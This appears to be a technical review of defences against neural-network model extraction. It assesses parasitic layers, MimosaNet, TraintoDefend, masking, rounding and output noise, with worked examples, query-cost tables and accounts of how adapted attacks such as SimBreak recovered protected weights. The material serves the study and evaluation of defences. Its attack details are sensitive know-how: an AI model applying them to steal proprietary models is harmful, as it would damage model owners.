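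Their general justification for M_adv is that two models which divide the input space in the same way have the same adversarial examples. Changing the output layer's biases provides a counterexample. No ReLU follows that layer, so the change moves the boundary between classes without moving any critical hyperplane. Changed adversarial examples therefore don't prove that the network has new or different hyperplanes.

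M_adv can also miss real changes. It leaves out images for which the boundary moved closer, and examples that still fool the protected network but now produce a different wrong answer, a change Chabanne and colleagues say they observed. More importantly for extraction, parasitic layers could add hundreds of small kinks for an attacker to sort through while hardly moving the class boundary. M_adv would then be low even though the attack had become harder.

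The experiments have no control, so we can't tell whether 25% is a large effect. The obvious control would be the same parasitic layers trained without noise in their labels. Another would be a LeNet with slightly altered output biases, which would show how high M_adv can get from a change that gives no protection.

The sample is also small, at 200 images. The 95% margin of error around an M_adv of 25% is therefore about 6 points either way, so the gap between 24.5% and 19% in the first column could easily be due to chance. A larger sample would fix this, but the test would still measure only the class boundary, while an extraction attack recovers signatures from the kinks in the network's output.

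### The missing extraction attack

Chabanne and colleagues acknowledged the gap. For future work, they proposed extending their proofs to measure how much information a protected network still leaks, and implementing an attack such as that of Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov. Chabanne's co-author Linda Guiga returned to the method in her doctoral thesis, *Software protections for artificial neural networks*, which again uses changes in adversarial examples to measure the effect on the network's structure.

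Later work on defences hasn't filled the gap. In 2025, Kurian and Aysu presented TraintoDefend as the first defence against cryptanalytic extraction, although the preprint by Chabanne and colleagues had appeared in May 2020. Parasitic layers have no result comparable to those for TraintoDefend, which was tested against real extraction attacks from the start. According to Wu and colleagues, Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected models within 48 hours. Wu and colleagues later broke TraintoDefend with an adapted attack.

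In 2021, such a test would have been difficult on LeNet because the standard version contains pooling layers, which shrink an image by reducing each small block of values to one number. The attacks of the time did not cover pooling, so Chabanne and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

This obstacle no longer exists. In September 2026, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* described a complete attack on a variant of LeNet-5 with two convolutional layers, 5 by 5 filters and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block. The attack recovered the architecture exactly and the weights as accurately as earlier methods that were given the architecture. It assumes 64-bit arithmetic and an attacker who can submit any numbers as input. Under those conditions, researchers could now compare how hard it is to extract a LeNet with and without parasitic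 layers.

### Do extra layers make extraction more expensive?

In theory, the extra neurons in parasitic layers, up to 1,792 per set, make more work for an attacker. When Chabanne and colleagues proposed the defence, finding the signs of the weights could still take an exponential amount of computation.

Each of the first three parasitic layers has 512 neurons. If the layers were fully connected and the attacker had to try every combination of signs, one layer would take 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, attempts. But all the neurons in a convolutional channel share one filter, and therefore one unknown sign. An attacker who recognises the convolutions has two signs to find in each of the first three layers and one in the last, so she needs at most 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 14 attempts. In 2023, polynomial-time sign recovery weakened the argument further by removing the need for an exponential search in other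 layers too.

Another objection is that many attackers have no reason to separate the parasitic layers from the rest of the network. Because the layers are part of the network that answers queries, an attacker who recovers all of it has a model as accurate as the protected one, and adversarial examples computed on her copy will work on the protected network. The parasitic layers add only about 300 weights for her to store. If she wants the original weights, four consecutive layers that almost copy their input would be conspicuous in the recovered network, and she could try deleting them.

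The best argument for the defence is that an attacker may never recover the whole network, because depth remains a serious obstacle. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2020 method for extracting signatures worked only on networks with a few layers. The later attack by Foerster and colleagues also stalled on a network with eight hidden layers. Four parasitic layers would take LeNet from two convolutional layers to six, which might be enough to prevent full recovery of a small network.

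Any such benefit would come from depth, and the frozen noise might contribute little to it. The benefit would probably also be temporary, since *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* cites later work that has extended complete extraction to deep fully connected networks. Its own experiments cover only two or three convolutional layers, so they don't show that the attack would succeed on six.

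Parasitic layers also change the architecture, so an attacker who assumes that the target is an ordinary LeNet will use the wrong equations. This protection was never complete, because one of the four attacks that Chabanne and colleagues set out to stop, by Rolnick and Körding, already assumed that the attacker didn't know the number of neurons in each layer.

The 2026 attack determines a convolutional network's architecture from the pattern of zeros in the weight vectors it recovers at critical points. For example, a neuron with a 5 by 5 filter depends on only 25 positions in its input, so its weight vector is zero everywhere else.

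1. The width of the non-zero patch gives the size of the filter.
2. The smallest distance between two patches gives the stride, which is how far the filter moves at each step.
3. Patches that are cut off at the edge of the image show that the layer surrounds its input with zeros.
4. The number of different filters among the patches gives the number of channels.
5. Points where two values tie for the maximum in a block reveal max pooling and the size of the block.

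This takes little extra effort, since the attacker needs the same weight vectors anyway. Recovering all the parameters of a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. Recovering the architecture took only about 214,000 of those queries and 17 seconds. The method also worked on a network whose three convolutional layers used a deliberate mix of filter sizes, strides and kinds of pooling.

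The attack might still need changes before it could handle parasitic layers. It assumes that each convolution acts on the whole output of the previous layer, whereas parasitic layers usually take 256 values and let the rest bypass them. If the owner picks those values at random, the 25 inputs of a parasitic neuron won't form a square in the original layer. But neighbouring parasitic neurons share most of their inputs. An attacker who knew about the defence could probably work out the arrangement from these overlaps, so the altered architecture seems more likely to delay her than to stop her.

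### Parasitic layers against physical measurements

An attacker with access to the device can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring its power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Fixed parasitic layers don't stop this kind of attack, so *Parasite*, by Chabanne, Danger, Guiga and Kühne, puts a different parasitic network at the model's input on each run.

*Parasite* simulated an electromagnetic attack on MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier with 71.41% accuracy without the attack. The attacker used 128 traces, each a record of the emissions during one run, to recover four convolutional layers. With a one-layer parasitic network and noise of 0.01, the paper reports that the stolen weights also gave 71.41% accuracy, so the defence had no visible effect on the copy's usefulness. With noise of 0.1, the copy's accuracy fell to 12.9%. The recovered weights were less accurate in deeper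 layers, as expected when each layer's errors affect the next.

The simulation gave the attacker perfect measurements, which the paper calls unrealistic, so a real attack with 128 traces would do worse. But 128 is a small number of traces, and these attacks look for a correlation between predicted and measured emissions, which is easier to detect with more traces if it is weak. An unrelated guess typically shows a correlation of about 0.09 by chance with 128 traces, and about 0.009 with 12,800. The noise from changing parasitic layers may therefore only increase the number of traces an attacker needs, just as fresh noise in PNI increases the number of gradients.

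How much this matters depends on how hard the attack is to begin with. In November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues simulated power analysis on complete, trained 16-bit networks. Their attack predicts how many bits will change in the chip's running total for each possible value of a weight. The next table gives the number of traces they needed to make a copy about as accurate as the original. The noise is measured in bits.

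| Network | Measurement noise | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, about 550,000 weights | None | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, 11 layers | None | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, 21 layers | None | More than 200,000 |
| 8 layers, about 550,000 weights | 4 | About 200,000 |
| 8 layers, about 550,000 weights | 8 | About 400,000 |
| 8 layers, about 550,000 weights | 16 | More than 800,000 |

The same kind of noise-free attack recovers a full key of AES, a standard cipher, from fewer than ten traces. Neural networks are harder to attack partly because rounding can make two neighbouring weight values produce identical totals. The values inside a trained network also vary less in deeper layers, which gives the attack less variation to correlate. Even with 150,000 noise-free traces, Qaiss and colleagues couldn't recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly, but an attacker who only wants a working copy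 doesn't need every weight to be exact.

Real measurements are far noisier than those in the table. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a noise level of 850 by matching their simulation to an earlier attack on a graphics processor. At that level, an attack using 12.24 million traces recovered only 33.9% of the first-layer weights of EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier, and 1.74% of the second-layer weights. A large network on such hardware is therefore difficult to extract by this method even without parasitic layers.

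Qaiss and colleagues also found that an attacker who recovers only the early layers can keep them and retrain the rest. This takes less data than training a copy from scratch and produces adversarial examples that work more often on the target. A defence at the model's input has the advantage of disrupting those early layers.

Parasitic layers may be more useful on simpler devices, where physical attacks are easier. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) reports that an attacker needs a few thousand measurements to steal all of a network's parameters. The networks studied were binarised, meaning each weight is either +1 or −1, so an attacker has only two values to choose between, compared with thousands for a 16-bit weight.

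An attacker can also combine measurements with queries. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Coqueret and colleagues used the electromagnetic emissions of a microcontroller to tell whether each ReLU was on or off, and used this to extract networks that return only labels. Such measurements could remove most of the confusion that fixed parasitic layers are meant to cause, because the attacker would see which neuron had switched instead of having to infer it from the output.

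### Masking as an alternative

Masking, a more established defence against physical attacks on hardware, splits each secret value into random shares and computes on them separately. For example, a secret bit b becomes a random bit r and a second bit that is 1 only if b and r differ. Each share looks random on its own, so the power used to process it doesn't reveal b.

Masking every operation requires much more hardware or running time. Dubey and colleagues built a masked circuit for a binarised digit classifier with three hidden layers of about 1,000 neurons. It needed 5.4 times as many logic blocks as the unprotected circuit, or 4.7 times with a better adder, but ran only 3% slower. For networks that run in software, *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* gives a proof of security and reports that masking makes them about 2 to 5 times slower.

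Masking has more overhead, but the evidence for it is much stronger. Dubey and colleagues recorded 2 million real power traces over a week and found no significant leakage in tests that examine one point at a time. More elaborate attacks combine two points to undo the masking, so the team also shuffled the order in which the circuit computes its neurons. The design then withstood at least 3 million traces.

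They argue that security against a few million traces is enough because cryptanalytic extraction would succeed with about as many queries. This is doubtful for their own network, whose neurons output only +1 or −1. Its answers change in jumps, so an attack that measures slopes would get zero almost everywhere. The comparison makes more sense for a ReLU network, although the complete extractions so far involve much smaller models.

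Parasitic layers would need far less computation than masking. One set takes about 77,000 multiplications, compared with roughly 400,000 for a standard LeNet. But the simulation in *Parasite* used 128 traces. Even though these were free of measurement noise, it is unclear whether the defence would hold against an attacker who collected thousands.

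## Have other defences trained into the weights survived adapted attacks?

No defence trained into the weights seems to have survived an adapted attack yet. TraintoDefend resisted a working extraction attack for 48 hours, but about a year later Wu and colleagues adapted the attack and recovered every signature in the protected layer of six test networks. MimosaNet, an older defence, is meant for a thief who already has the weights, and its designers didn't test it against queries. Like parasitic layers, both defences change the inside of a network but keep its answers the same or nearly the same.

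### MimosaNet: a network too fragile to alter

*MIMOSANET* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) considers a thief who copies a network's weights and alters them slightly so that the owner can't prove where they came from. Ordinary networks tolerate such changes well. MimosaNet rewrites a trained network so that it gives the same answers but stops working when anyone changes its weights.

One technique, decomposition, replaces a neuron with two scaled copies of itself whose outgoing weights are large and nearly cancel. If the original neuron has an outgoing weight of 1, two half-strength copies with outgoing weights of 1,000 and −998 together contribute 500 − 499 = 1 times the original activation, so the network's answers don't change. But if the thief raises the 1,000 by 1%, the contribution rises from 1 to 6.

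MimosaNet also adds deceptive neurons. In the simplest version, these come in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so their effects cancel out until noise is added. Decomposing these neurons as well makes the pairs harder for someone inspecting the weights to spot.

Szentannai and colleagues tested this on a toy network with two hidden neurons and on an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The classifier started at 98.4% accuracy and lost at most 0.2 percentage points when they added 5% noise to its weights. After the transformation, accuracy began to fall when the noise reached about one part in ten million, and noise of less than 1% reduced it to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Further training did similar damage.

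They also trained new networks to imitate the hidden layers, using a million random inputs. The best imitations reached 64% to 71% accuracy when the original network had 9 extra neurons, but none exceeded 13% when it had 36 or more.

None of these tests tried to recover weights from queries. Kurian and Aysu list deceptive neurons among the defences against query-based extraction, but an attacker using cryptanalysis would probably never notice them. The two neurons in a simple deceptive pair share a critical hyperplane and cancel on both sides of it, so the output has no kink there. The two halves of a decomposed neuron also share a hyperplane, and the attacker would measure their sum, which is the original neuron. She would recover the compact network, without the decoys or the fragility. Rounding errors from the large cancelling weights might make her measurements less precise, but the defence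 does not rely on them.

### TraintoDefend: making neurons alike

Kurian and Aysu designed their defence around the extraction attack itself. Because the attacker needs critical points where only one neuron switches, TraintoDefend trains neurons in the same layer to have similar weights, so that they switch together and mix in her measurements. It does this by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

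loss = task loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of two neurons in the same layer, the sum runs over the chosen pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper's formula compares only neighbouring neurons, which gives 7 pairs in a layer of eight, but its text gives 28, the number of all possible pairs.

The owner can apply the penalty to the first layer alone. Kurian and Aysu argue that this protects the whole network, because an attacker needs the first layer's outputs to work out the second layer. The defence doesn't make the finished network larger or slower, but unlike parasitic layers, it requires the owner to retrain the model.

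They tested it with the attack program and network designs of Foerster and colleagues. Extracting the unprotected networks took between 14 minutes and 4 hours. The protected networks withstood the same attack for 48 hours, when the test ended. On seven MNIST networks, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.92 points to a gain of 0.83. These were weak classifiers, with 70% to 91% accuracy before protection, so the results show little about how protection would affect the accuracy of a strong one.

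The extraction times probably cover only the first layer. The table lists 12,560 parameters beside them whether the network has two, three or eight hidden layers, and 12,560 is the number of weights and biases in a first layer with 784 inputs and 16 neurons. This would also explain how an eight-layer network could count as extracted in about three hours, when Foerster and colleagues' program had stalled at the fourth layer of a network that size.

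### Was it the first?

The paper's title calls TraintoDefend the "first defense" against cryptanalytic extraction, and Wu and colleagues repeat the claim. In NC State's announcement, *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* (2025), Kurian said there had previously been no way to defend against these attacks.

The dates contradict this. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov released their attack in March 2020. Chabanne and colleagues released parasitic layers that May, naming the attack as one of their targets, and published the work at a security conference in 2021. Kurian and Aysu don't cite it. MimosaNet is older than both but has a weaker claim because it addresses a different threat.

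TraintoDefend may still be the first such defence whose designers tested it against a working cryptanalytic attack. This claim is narrower but arguably more important, because the test gave others a concrete result to challenge.

### When do similar neurons mix?

The earlier worked example shows a problem with the reasoning behind TraintoDefend. Neuron A has weights (2, −1) and an outgoing weight of 3, and neuron B has an outgoing weight of 2. Suppose training makes B's weights identical to A's. The neurons now always switch together, and the slopes change by

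3 × (2, −1) + 2 × (2, −1) = (10, −5)

Dividing by the first entry gives (1, −0.5), which is the correct signature for both neurons. Kurian and Aysu describe the mixed signature as incorrect, but their formula gives the correct one when the weights are equal. The two identical neurons act as one neuron with an outgoing weight of 5. Wu and colleagues likewise note that an attacker can reuse one recovered signature for all identical neurons.

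Mixing two neurons in one measurement causes errors only if the neurons differ. Suppose B's weights are (1.9, −1.1). A measurement that crosses both hyperplanes gives slope changes of (9.8, −5.2) and a signature of about (1, −0.53), which is wrong for both neurons. But along the line x₂ = 2, A switches at x₁ = 1 and B at about 1.16. An attacker who takes steps of 0.01 around A's critical point never reaches B's, so she measures A alone. At x₂ = 20, the gap between the two critical points is ten times wider.

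The penalty can also fall without the neurons' signatures becoming more alike. Dividing all the first layer's weights and biases by ten and multiplying the next layer's incoming weights by ten reduces the squared distances a hundredfold, but leaves the network's answers and the signatures unchanged. In one protected network, the weights shrank from a range of about ±2.5 to about ±0.2, so part of the apparent similarity may come from a change of scale.

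Kurian and Aysu also estimated the attack's chance of success from the gap between two neurons' hyperplanes. For the least similar pair in one network, their estimate fell from 0.74 to 0.0017. The estimate is the chance that a random input lands in the gap, but an attacker searches for a hyperplane and then takes small steps around it, so her success depends on whether the gap is wider than her steps.

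### How SimBreak got past the defence

Wu and colleagues first checked whether similar neurons switch together. They used the existing attack to find critical points in six protected MNIST networks that Kurian and Aysu had published, then tested 1,571 directions around each point. With steps of up to about 0.00003, none of the roughly 1.6 million tests crossed more than one first-layer hyperplane. With steps of 0.0001, 15 did, and with steps of 0.001, about 1% did. The attacker could therefore still measure the neurons separately.

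The old attack failed at the next stage, grouping the measurements that came from the same neuron. With 784 inputs, it matched two signatures if about ten of their weights agreed after rescaling, however much the others differed. It also merged groups through chains of matches, so a single wrong match could join two neurons' measurements. This rule made no errors on four unprotected networks, but on the protected versions it put every neuron in the first layer into one group.

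The data may have made this failure more likely. Some pixels near the edge of MNIST images are always blank, so the task loss does not affect their weights. The similarity penalty still pulls those weights together across neurons, which could produce ten matching weights even if the neurons respond differently to the digits.

Kurian and Aysu reported that the attack found too few groups, collected more critical points and tried again without success. They took this as evidence that some neurons shared a signature, but the signatures were different and the program was grouping them wrongly.

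SimBreak, the adapted attack, changes how the program groups signatures. It groups two signatures if a single scale factor makes them agree on all the weights measured in both and also makes their biases agree. The bias check separates neurons whose hyperplanes are parallel but in different places. On all six networks, the share of first-layer signatures recovered rose from 0% to 100%.

| Hidden layers | Wrong matches under the old rule | Critical points SimBreak used | Largest relative error |
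|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 neurons | 83 | 27 | 2⁻²⁴·⁰⁴ |
| 2 of 16 neurons | 337 | 52 | 2⁻²³·⁸¹ |
| 2 of 32 neurons | 12,338 | 97 | 2⁻²³·⁶⁶ |
| 2 of 64 neurons | 50,074 | 200 | 2⁻²²·²⁷ |
| 3 of 16 neurons | Not reported | 50 | 2⁻²³·⁸³ |
| 8 of 16 neurons | Not reported | 56 | 2⁻²³·⁹⁸ |

The largest error, 2⁻²²·²⁷, is about two parts in ten million. SimBreak needed only three or four critical points per neuron, so the defence added little work to the attack once the grouping was right.

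This result covers only the signatures in the protected layer. Wu and colleagues did not report recovering the signs or the later layers. The signs should be feasible to recover in these networks, because 784 inputs give an attacker plenty of freedom to move each of the neurons, at most 64, separately. Deeper layers may still be difficult to extract, but that was already true without TraintoDefend.

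### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack shows only that one program failed under particular settings. If the program keeps grouping signatures by a rule that can't separate them, running it for longer provides almost no further evidence about the defence. This applies even to the 48-hour limit, which was twelve times as long as the longest successful extraction.

In their paper, Kurian and Aysu wrote that an attack would still take only polynomial time and that the defence did not improve theoretical security. Kurian sounded more confident in NC State's announcement, saying "We know this mechanism works", though Aysu added that attackers would eventually find a way around security measures.

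PNI did well against ordinary PGD but lost its advantage when attackers averaged out its noise. Other defences have also done well against the original attack and worse against an adapted one. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* that rounding a network's answers stopped the original extraction attack, but that they could still recover models by adapting it.

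Carlini and colleagues gave a reason to expect this in their 2020 paper. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand attackers who can choose the inputs, while engineers don't usually design neural networks with such attacks in mind. A defence added afterwards therefore needs testing by people who know how it works and can adapt their attacks to it.

Such a test should check each stage of the attack separately. Researchers can use the true weights to diagnose a failure, as Wu and colleagues did when they checked which neurons switched. They can then see whether a revised attack works without them. If the attacker can't find critical points or measure signatures, the defence may have removed information she needs. If she has good signatures but sorts them badly, the defence has only exposed a weakness in her program.

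### Adapting an attack to parasitic layers

No published work has tested extraction against parasitic layers, so we can only infer what an adapted attacker would do. She would probably start by no longer assuming that she knows the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* shows that small convolutional networks can be extracted without that assumption. Its proof assumes that all the convolutional layers come before the fully connected ones, but an owner could insert parasitic layers later in the network. This gap in the proof looks repairable, because a parasitic neuron would still depend on only a few values from the layer before it.

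She would then need to separate kinks that lie close together. Suppose an original neuron switches when its value z is zero, and a parasitic neuron that nearly copies it switches at z = 0.01. A long step would cross both kinks and mix their effects, so she would need a step short enough to cross only one. As with TraintoDefend, the defence would have to place the kinks closer together than the attacker's smallest usable step, while keeping the neurons different enough for the mixture to mislead her.

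The attacker would also have to fix the grouping step. A program that treats up to 512 neurons in a parasitic layer separately would need many measurements for each. Since those neurons share at most two filters, an adapted program could look for the same filter at different positions and combine the measurements, so the large number of neurons might help the attacker.

The comparison with TraintoDefend has limits. SimBreak worked on the first layer, where the attacker controls the inputs directly and can measure every weight. Parasitic layers usually sit deeper, where many of the preceding neurons are off and errors from earlier layers carry over. Even with a better grouping rule, the attacker would still have to extract four extra layers.

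There is also less evidence about parasitic layers. Kurian and Aysu showed that their defence stopped an existing attack, which allowed Wu and colleagues to find out why. The only measure for parasitic layers is M_adv, which tracks changes in adversarial examples, so we don't know whether an unmodified attack would fail, or at which stage.

Chabanne and colleagues suggested swapping the parasitic layers between queries, and *Parasite* later did this against physical attacks. Swapping would pose a different problem for SimBreak, which compares measurements of one fixed network. Wu and colleagues explicitly excluded defences that alter the answers while the network is running.

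## Does random noise in the answers stop a model from being copied?

Random noise can make a network's weights much harder to recover, but it does little to stop an attacker who trains a copy on the answers. Noise that averages to zero can only delay this attacker, because the errors cancel over enough queries. Some defences instead distort the answers in a consistent, harmful direction. These work better but lose much of their effect if the attacker ignores the probabilities and uses only the predicted label.

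### What averaging costs

An attacker who wants the weights has to measure slopes. Suppose the owner adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every score. She queries two points a distance h apart, K times each, and divides the difference between the two averages by h. Each average has variance s²/K, so the slope estimate has variance 2s²/(Kh²). To get a standard error of e, she needs

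K = 2s² / (h²e²)

draws at each point. If s, h and e are all 0.01, K is 20,000, which makes 40,000 queries for a single slope.

The attacker can easily reduce the repeats by taking a longer step, because making h ten times longer makes K a hundred times smaller. The attack by Carlini and colleagues on a network with 100,480 parameters took about 3 million queries without noise. The table shows roughly what this attack would cost if the attacker had to repeat every query K times, with s and e at 0.01. The price is $1 per 1,000 queries, the low end of the range that *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gave for image classification services.

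| Step h | Draws per point, K | Total queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 60 billion | $60 million |
| 0.1 | 200 | 600 million | $600,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 million | $6,000 |

The original attack used steps of about 0.000001 to 0.00001. With a step of 0.000001, K would be 2 trillion, so even weak noise stops the attack as written.

The step can't be longer than the distance to the next critical hyperplane. In the earlier example with two neurons, A switches at x₁ = 1 and B at x₁ = −2 along the line x₂ = 2, so a step to the left from A's critical point can be up to 3 long. With a step of that length, one query at each end gives a slope error of only about 0.005. Larger networks have more hyperplanes, so the steps have to be shorter. The attacker also needs a reliable way to tell whether a step has crossed a hyperplane. Abad and colleagues found that lengthening the steps can reduce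 accuracy in low-precision arithmetic, because their check then accepts steps that cross one. Noise could cause the same error in such a check.

Parasitic layers might make noise more effective. If their extra kinks halved the longest usable step, K would quadruple. This would only work if the kinks were large enough, because the attacker can safely step over a kink that changes the slope by much less than e.

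An error of 0.01 is also large, and each further decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many draws. Measuring slopes to one part in a million with steps of 0.1 would take 20 billion draws per point. Attacks on deep networks need this precision because errors grow from layer to layer. Noise in the output may therefore protect the later layers even if the attacker can make enough draws to recover the first.

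### Noise inside the network

PNI adds noise to the weights or activations, which changes where the neurons switch. Suppose a neuron's value z receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ before the ReLU. Its average output is

z · Φ(z/τ) + τ · φ(z/τ)

where φ is the Gaussian density. If τ is roughly constant nearby, the slope of this average is Φ(z/τ), which rises from 2% of its full value at z = −2τ to 98% at z = 2τ. Averaging therefore doesn't bring back the sharp kink of the noiseless network. It gives a gradual bend about 4τ wide.

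In a small network, an attacker could measure the slopes on either side of the bend and subtract them as before. Because PNI's noise has mean zero, this would give her the stored weights. In a large network, the bends may overlap. In the first layer of He and colleagues' trained ResNet-20, τ is about 0.146 times the typical size of z. If z varies across images like a Gaussian variable, each neuron is within its bend for about 23% of images. The first layer has 16 channels of 32 by 32 neurons, so several thousand neurons would be within their bends for any one image. An attacker looking for isolated kinks would have trouble however many answers she averaged, and would need a method that fits smooth bends instead.

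An owner who relied on this would have to draw new noise for every query. PNI draws weight noise once per forward pass, and servers often process a batch of queries in one pass. The network would then use the same noisy weights for every query in the batch, and it would have sharp kinks again for that pass. An attacker who got her queries into one batch could compare their answers without the noise causing differences between them.

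These are only inferences, because the main studies of PNI test it against adversarial examples, not extraction. The closest evidence is that the ZOO attack succeeded less often against PNI, which suggests the noise interferes with slope measurements. He et al. tested PNI with a substitute network but didn't measure how closely the substitute copied it.

PNI would probably do less to stop someone training a copy. The noise barely changed the ResNet-20's accuracy on clean images, so its noisy labels should be nearly as useful for training as labels from a model without noise.

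### Noise tied to the input

An owner can prevent simple averaging by computing the noise from the query, for example with a cryptographic hash, so that a repeated query always gets the same answer. But the attacker can replace 20,000 repeats with 20,000 slightly different inputs. The network's score hardly changes between them, while the hash gives each one unrelated noise, so the errors still cancel when averaged.

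This kind of averaging would not remove noise that changes slowly from one input to the next. But such noise would add nearly the same slope on both sides of a critical point, so it would cancel when the attacker subtracted the two slopes. The most troublesome noise would vary over distances similar to her step, or have kinks of its own. Parasitic layers are meant to provide a fixed function with extra kinks.

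### Rounding the answers

Rounding is a simple example of an error that depends on the input. Noman and colleagues tested it in 2026 by rounding a network's score to the nearest multiple of 2^(1−N), where N is the number of bits. At N = 32 the average error was about one part in 10 billion, too small for a user to notice. The original extraction attack worked in eight of nine trials at N = 64. It failed in every trial at N = 32 or below, because the differences it measures were smaller than the rounding step.

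Their adapted attack takes the longest step it can and counts how many rounding levels the score crosses. If the score crosses 64 levels, rounding changes the slope by at most about 1.5%. The program quadruples the step until the count is high enough, and halves it if a check at the midpoint suggests the step has crossed a hyperplane. Once it has the slopes, it proceeds much like the original attack.

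The main tests used two small networks, one with 20 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, the other twice that size. Each network had three versions with different random seeds.

| Bits, N | Rounding step | 10 hidden neurons | 20 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 32 | 0.000002 or less | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 | 0.000008 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 | 0.00003 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 14 or fewer | 0.0001 or more | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

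A copy counts as successful here if its average error was less than half the average size of the original's output, which is a loose standard. At N = 32 the best copies had errors of about 0.01%, but at N = 20 the error could be nearly 10%.

Noman and colleagues attribute the failures at 16 bits to the limited room between hyperplanes. They argue that a step long enough to cross many rounding levels would also cross a hyperplane. That limit must exist at some level of rounding, but it may not explain these failures. At 16 bits, crossing 64 levels takes a change of only 0.002 in the score. Their error figures imply that scores averaged about 1.5 in size, so a step within one region should often produce such a change. The program itself may be partly responsible for the failures.

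Noman and colleagues recommend rounding to 8 bits as safe, but in a single trial they extracted a network with two hidden layers at 8 bits, with an error of 11.4%. The attack failed on that network only at 4 bits. Rounding also increased the number of queries the attack needed. On a network with 40 hidden neurons, the attack took 7.7 million queries at 32 bits and 12.2 million at 18 bits. At 16 bits it used 31.5 million and still failed. Noman and colleagues therefore suggest combining rounding with limits on the number of queries.

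### Can noise hide the weights from unlimited queries?

Grana (2020), in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In linear and logistic regression, adding noise to the inputs can prevent an attacker from learning the true parameters, even with infinitely many queries.

The result depends on an unusual kind of noise. Take a model that predicts α + βx. Before using an input x, the service adds γ times a Gaussian number whose mean is x and whose standard deviation is λ. The answer becomes

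α + (1 + γ)βx + βγλε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The last term averages to zero, but the slope the attacker sees is (1 + γ)β. If β is 2 and γ is 0.5, she will measure a slope of 3 however many queries she sends.

The service hides the slope by stretching every input by half, so it answers with the wrong slope. The random part of the noise isn't needed for this, since she still gets 3 when λ = 0 and there is no randomness. Ordinary noise with mean zero would give β(x + ξ), which averages to βx and reveals the true slope. Grana makes a similar point about noise on the output.

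Honest users get distorted answers too. The mean squared error in the answers is (βγ)²(Var(x) + λ²). If the inputs have a variance of 1, the typical error in an answer is at least as large as the attacker's error in the slope. The error can be less noticeable in logistic regression, because probabilities level off near 0 and 1. With α = 2, β = 3 and γ = 0.1, stretching an input of 1 changes the average log-odds from 5 to 5.3, but the probability only from 99.3% to 99.5%. For an input of −1, however, the probability falls from 27% to 21%. The error in the probabilities is therefore small only if most inputs lie far from the decision boundary, as they did in Grana's example.

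The defence also requires a fairly naive attacker. Grana assumes that the attacker uses ordinary regression and doesn't know the noise settings. An attacker who knows λ can work out β from the slope and the scatter of the answers. For instance, with λ = 0.4 and a slope of 3, the scatter is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so β = 3 − 0.4/0.4 = 2. Adding output noise of unknown strength would block this calculation.

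Even if the settings stay secret, she can copy the model that the service uses, with its slope of 3, as Grana acknowledges. The method protects an owner who wants to keep the parameter itself secret, such as the effect of an advertisement on sales. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, describes the result as a proof that input perturbations prevent parameter stealing from these models, but it omits the conditions. PNI doesn't meet them, because its noise has mean zero for every input.

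### Why a trained copy can ignore random errors

An attacker who trains a copy doesn't need to repeat queries to average out the noise. Training fits one function to many examples, so errors in the answers to similar pictures partly cancel. If 100 similar pictures each have a true probability of 0.8 for some class, and the owner adds independent noise of 0.1 to each answer, the average answer is off by only about 0.01. Each new picture also gives the copy information about other parts of the input space.

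Random label errors cancel in a similar way. Suppose there are ten classes and the owner replaces 10% of the labels with random wrong ones. Among similar pictures, the right label still appears 90% of the time and each wrong label about 1% of the time. A copy that learns the most common label therefore learns the right one, although it may need more examples.

Errors must push in a consistent direction to do lasting damage. A noise transition matrix, which is a table of the rates at which each class turns into each other class, can produce such errors. With three classes, for example, the table might leave 60% of each probability in place and move 40% to the next class in a cycle. True probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 then become 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14, so the top class stays the same but the second looks almost as likely. The model's owner can train the table's entries to harm a simulated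 copy as much as possible.

If the server returns these altered probabilities directly, repeating the query doesn't help an attacker. But an attacker who knows the table can recover the original probabilities by solving three linear equations, and one who doesn't know it can still train a copy on the top class. The owner could change the top class as well, but then honest users would get wrong answers.

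### Deceptive probabilities

Lee and colleagues designed a distortion that is harder to undo. Their reverse sigmoid replaces each probability y with

y − β(S(γ · S⁻¹(y)) − ½)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. S is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β and γ are settings that the owner chooses. With two classes, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.81, 0.99 becomes 0.82, and 0.999 becomes 0.76. The network looks less sure of its clearest case than of the others. Different true probabilities can also give the same answer, so the attacker can't simply reverse the formula.

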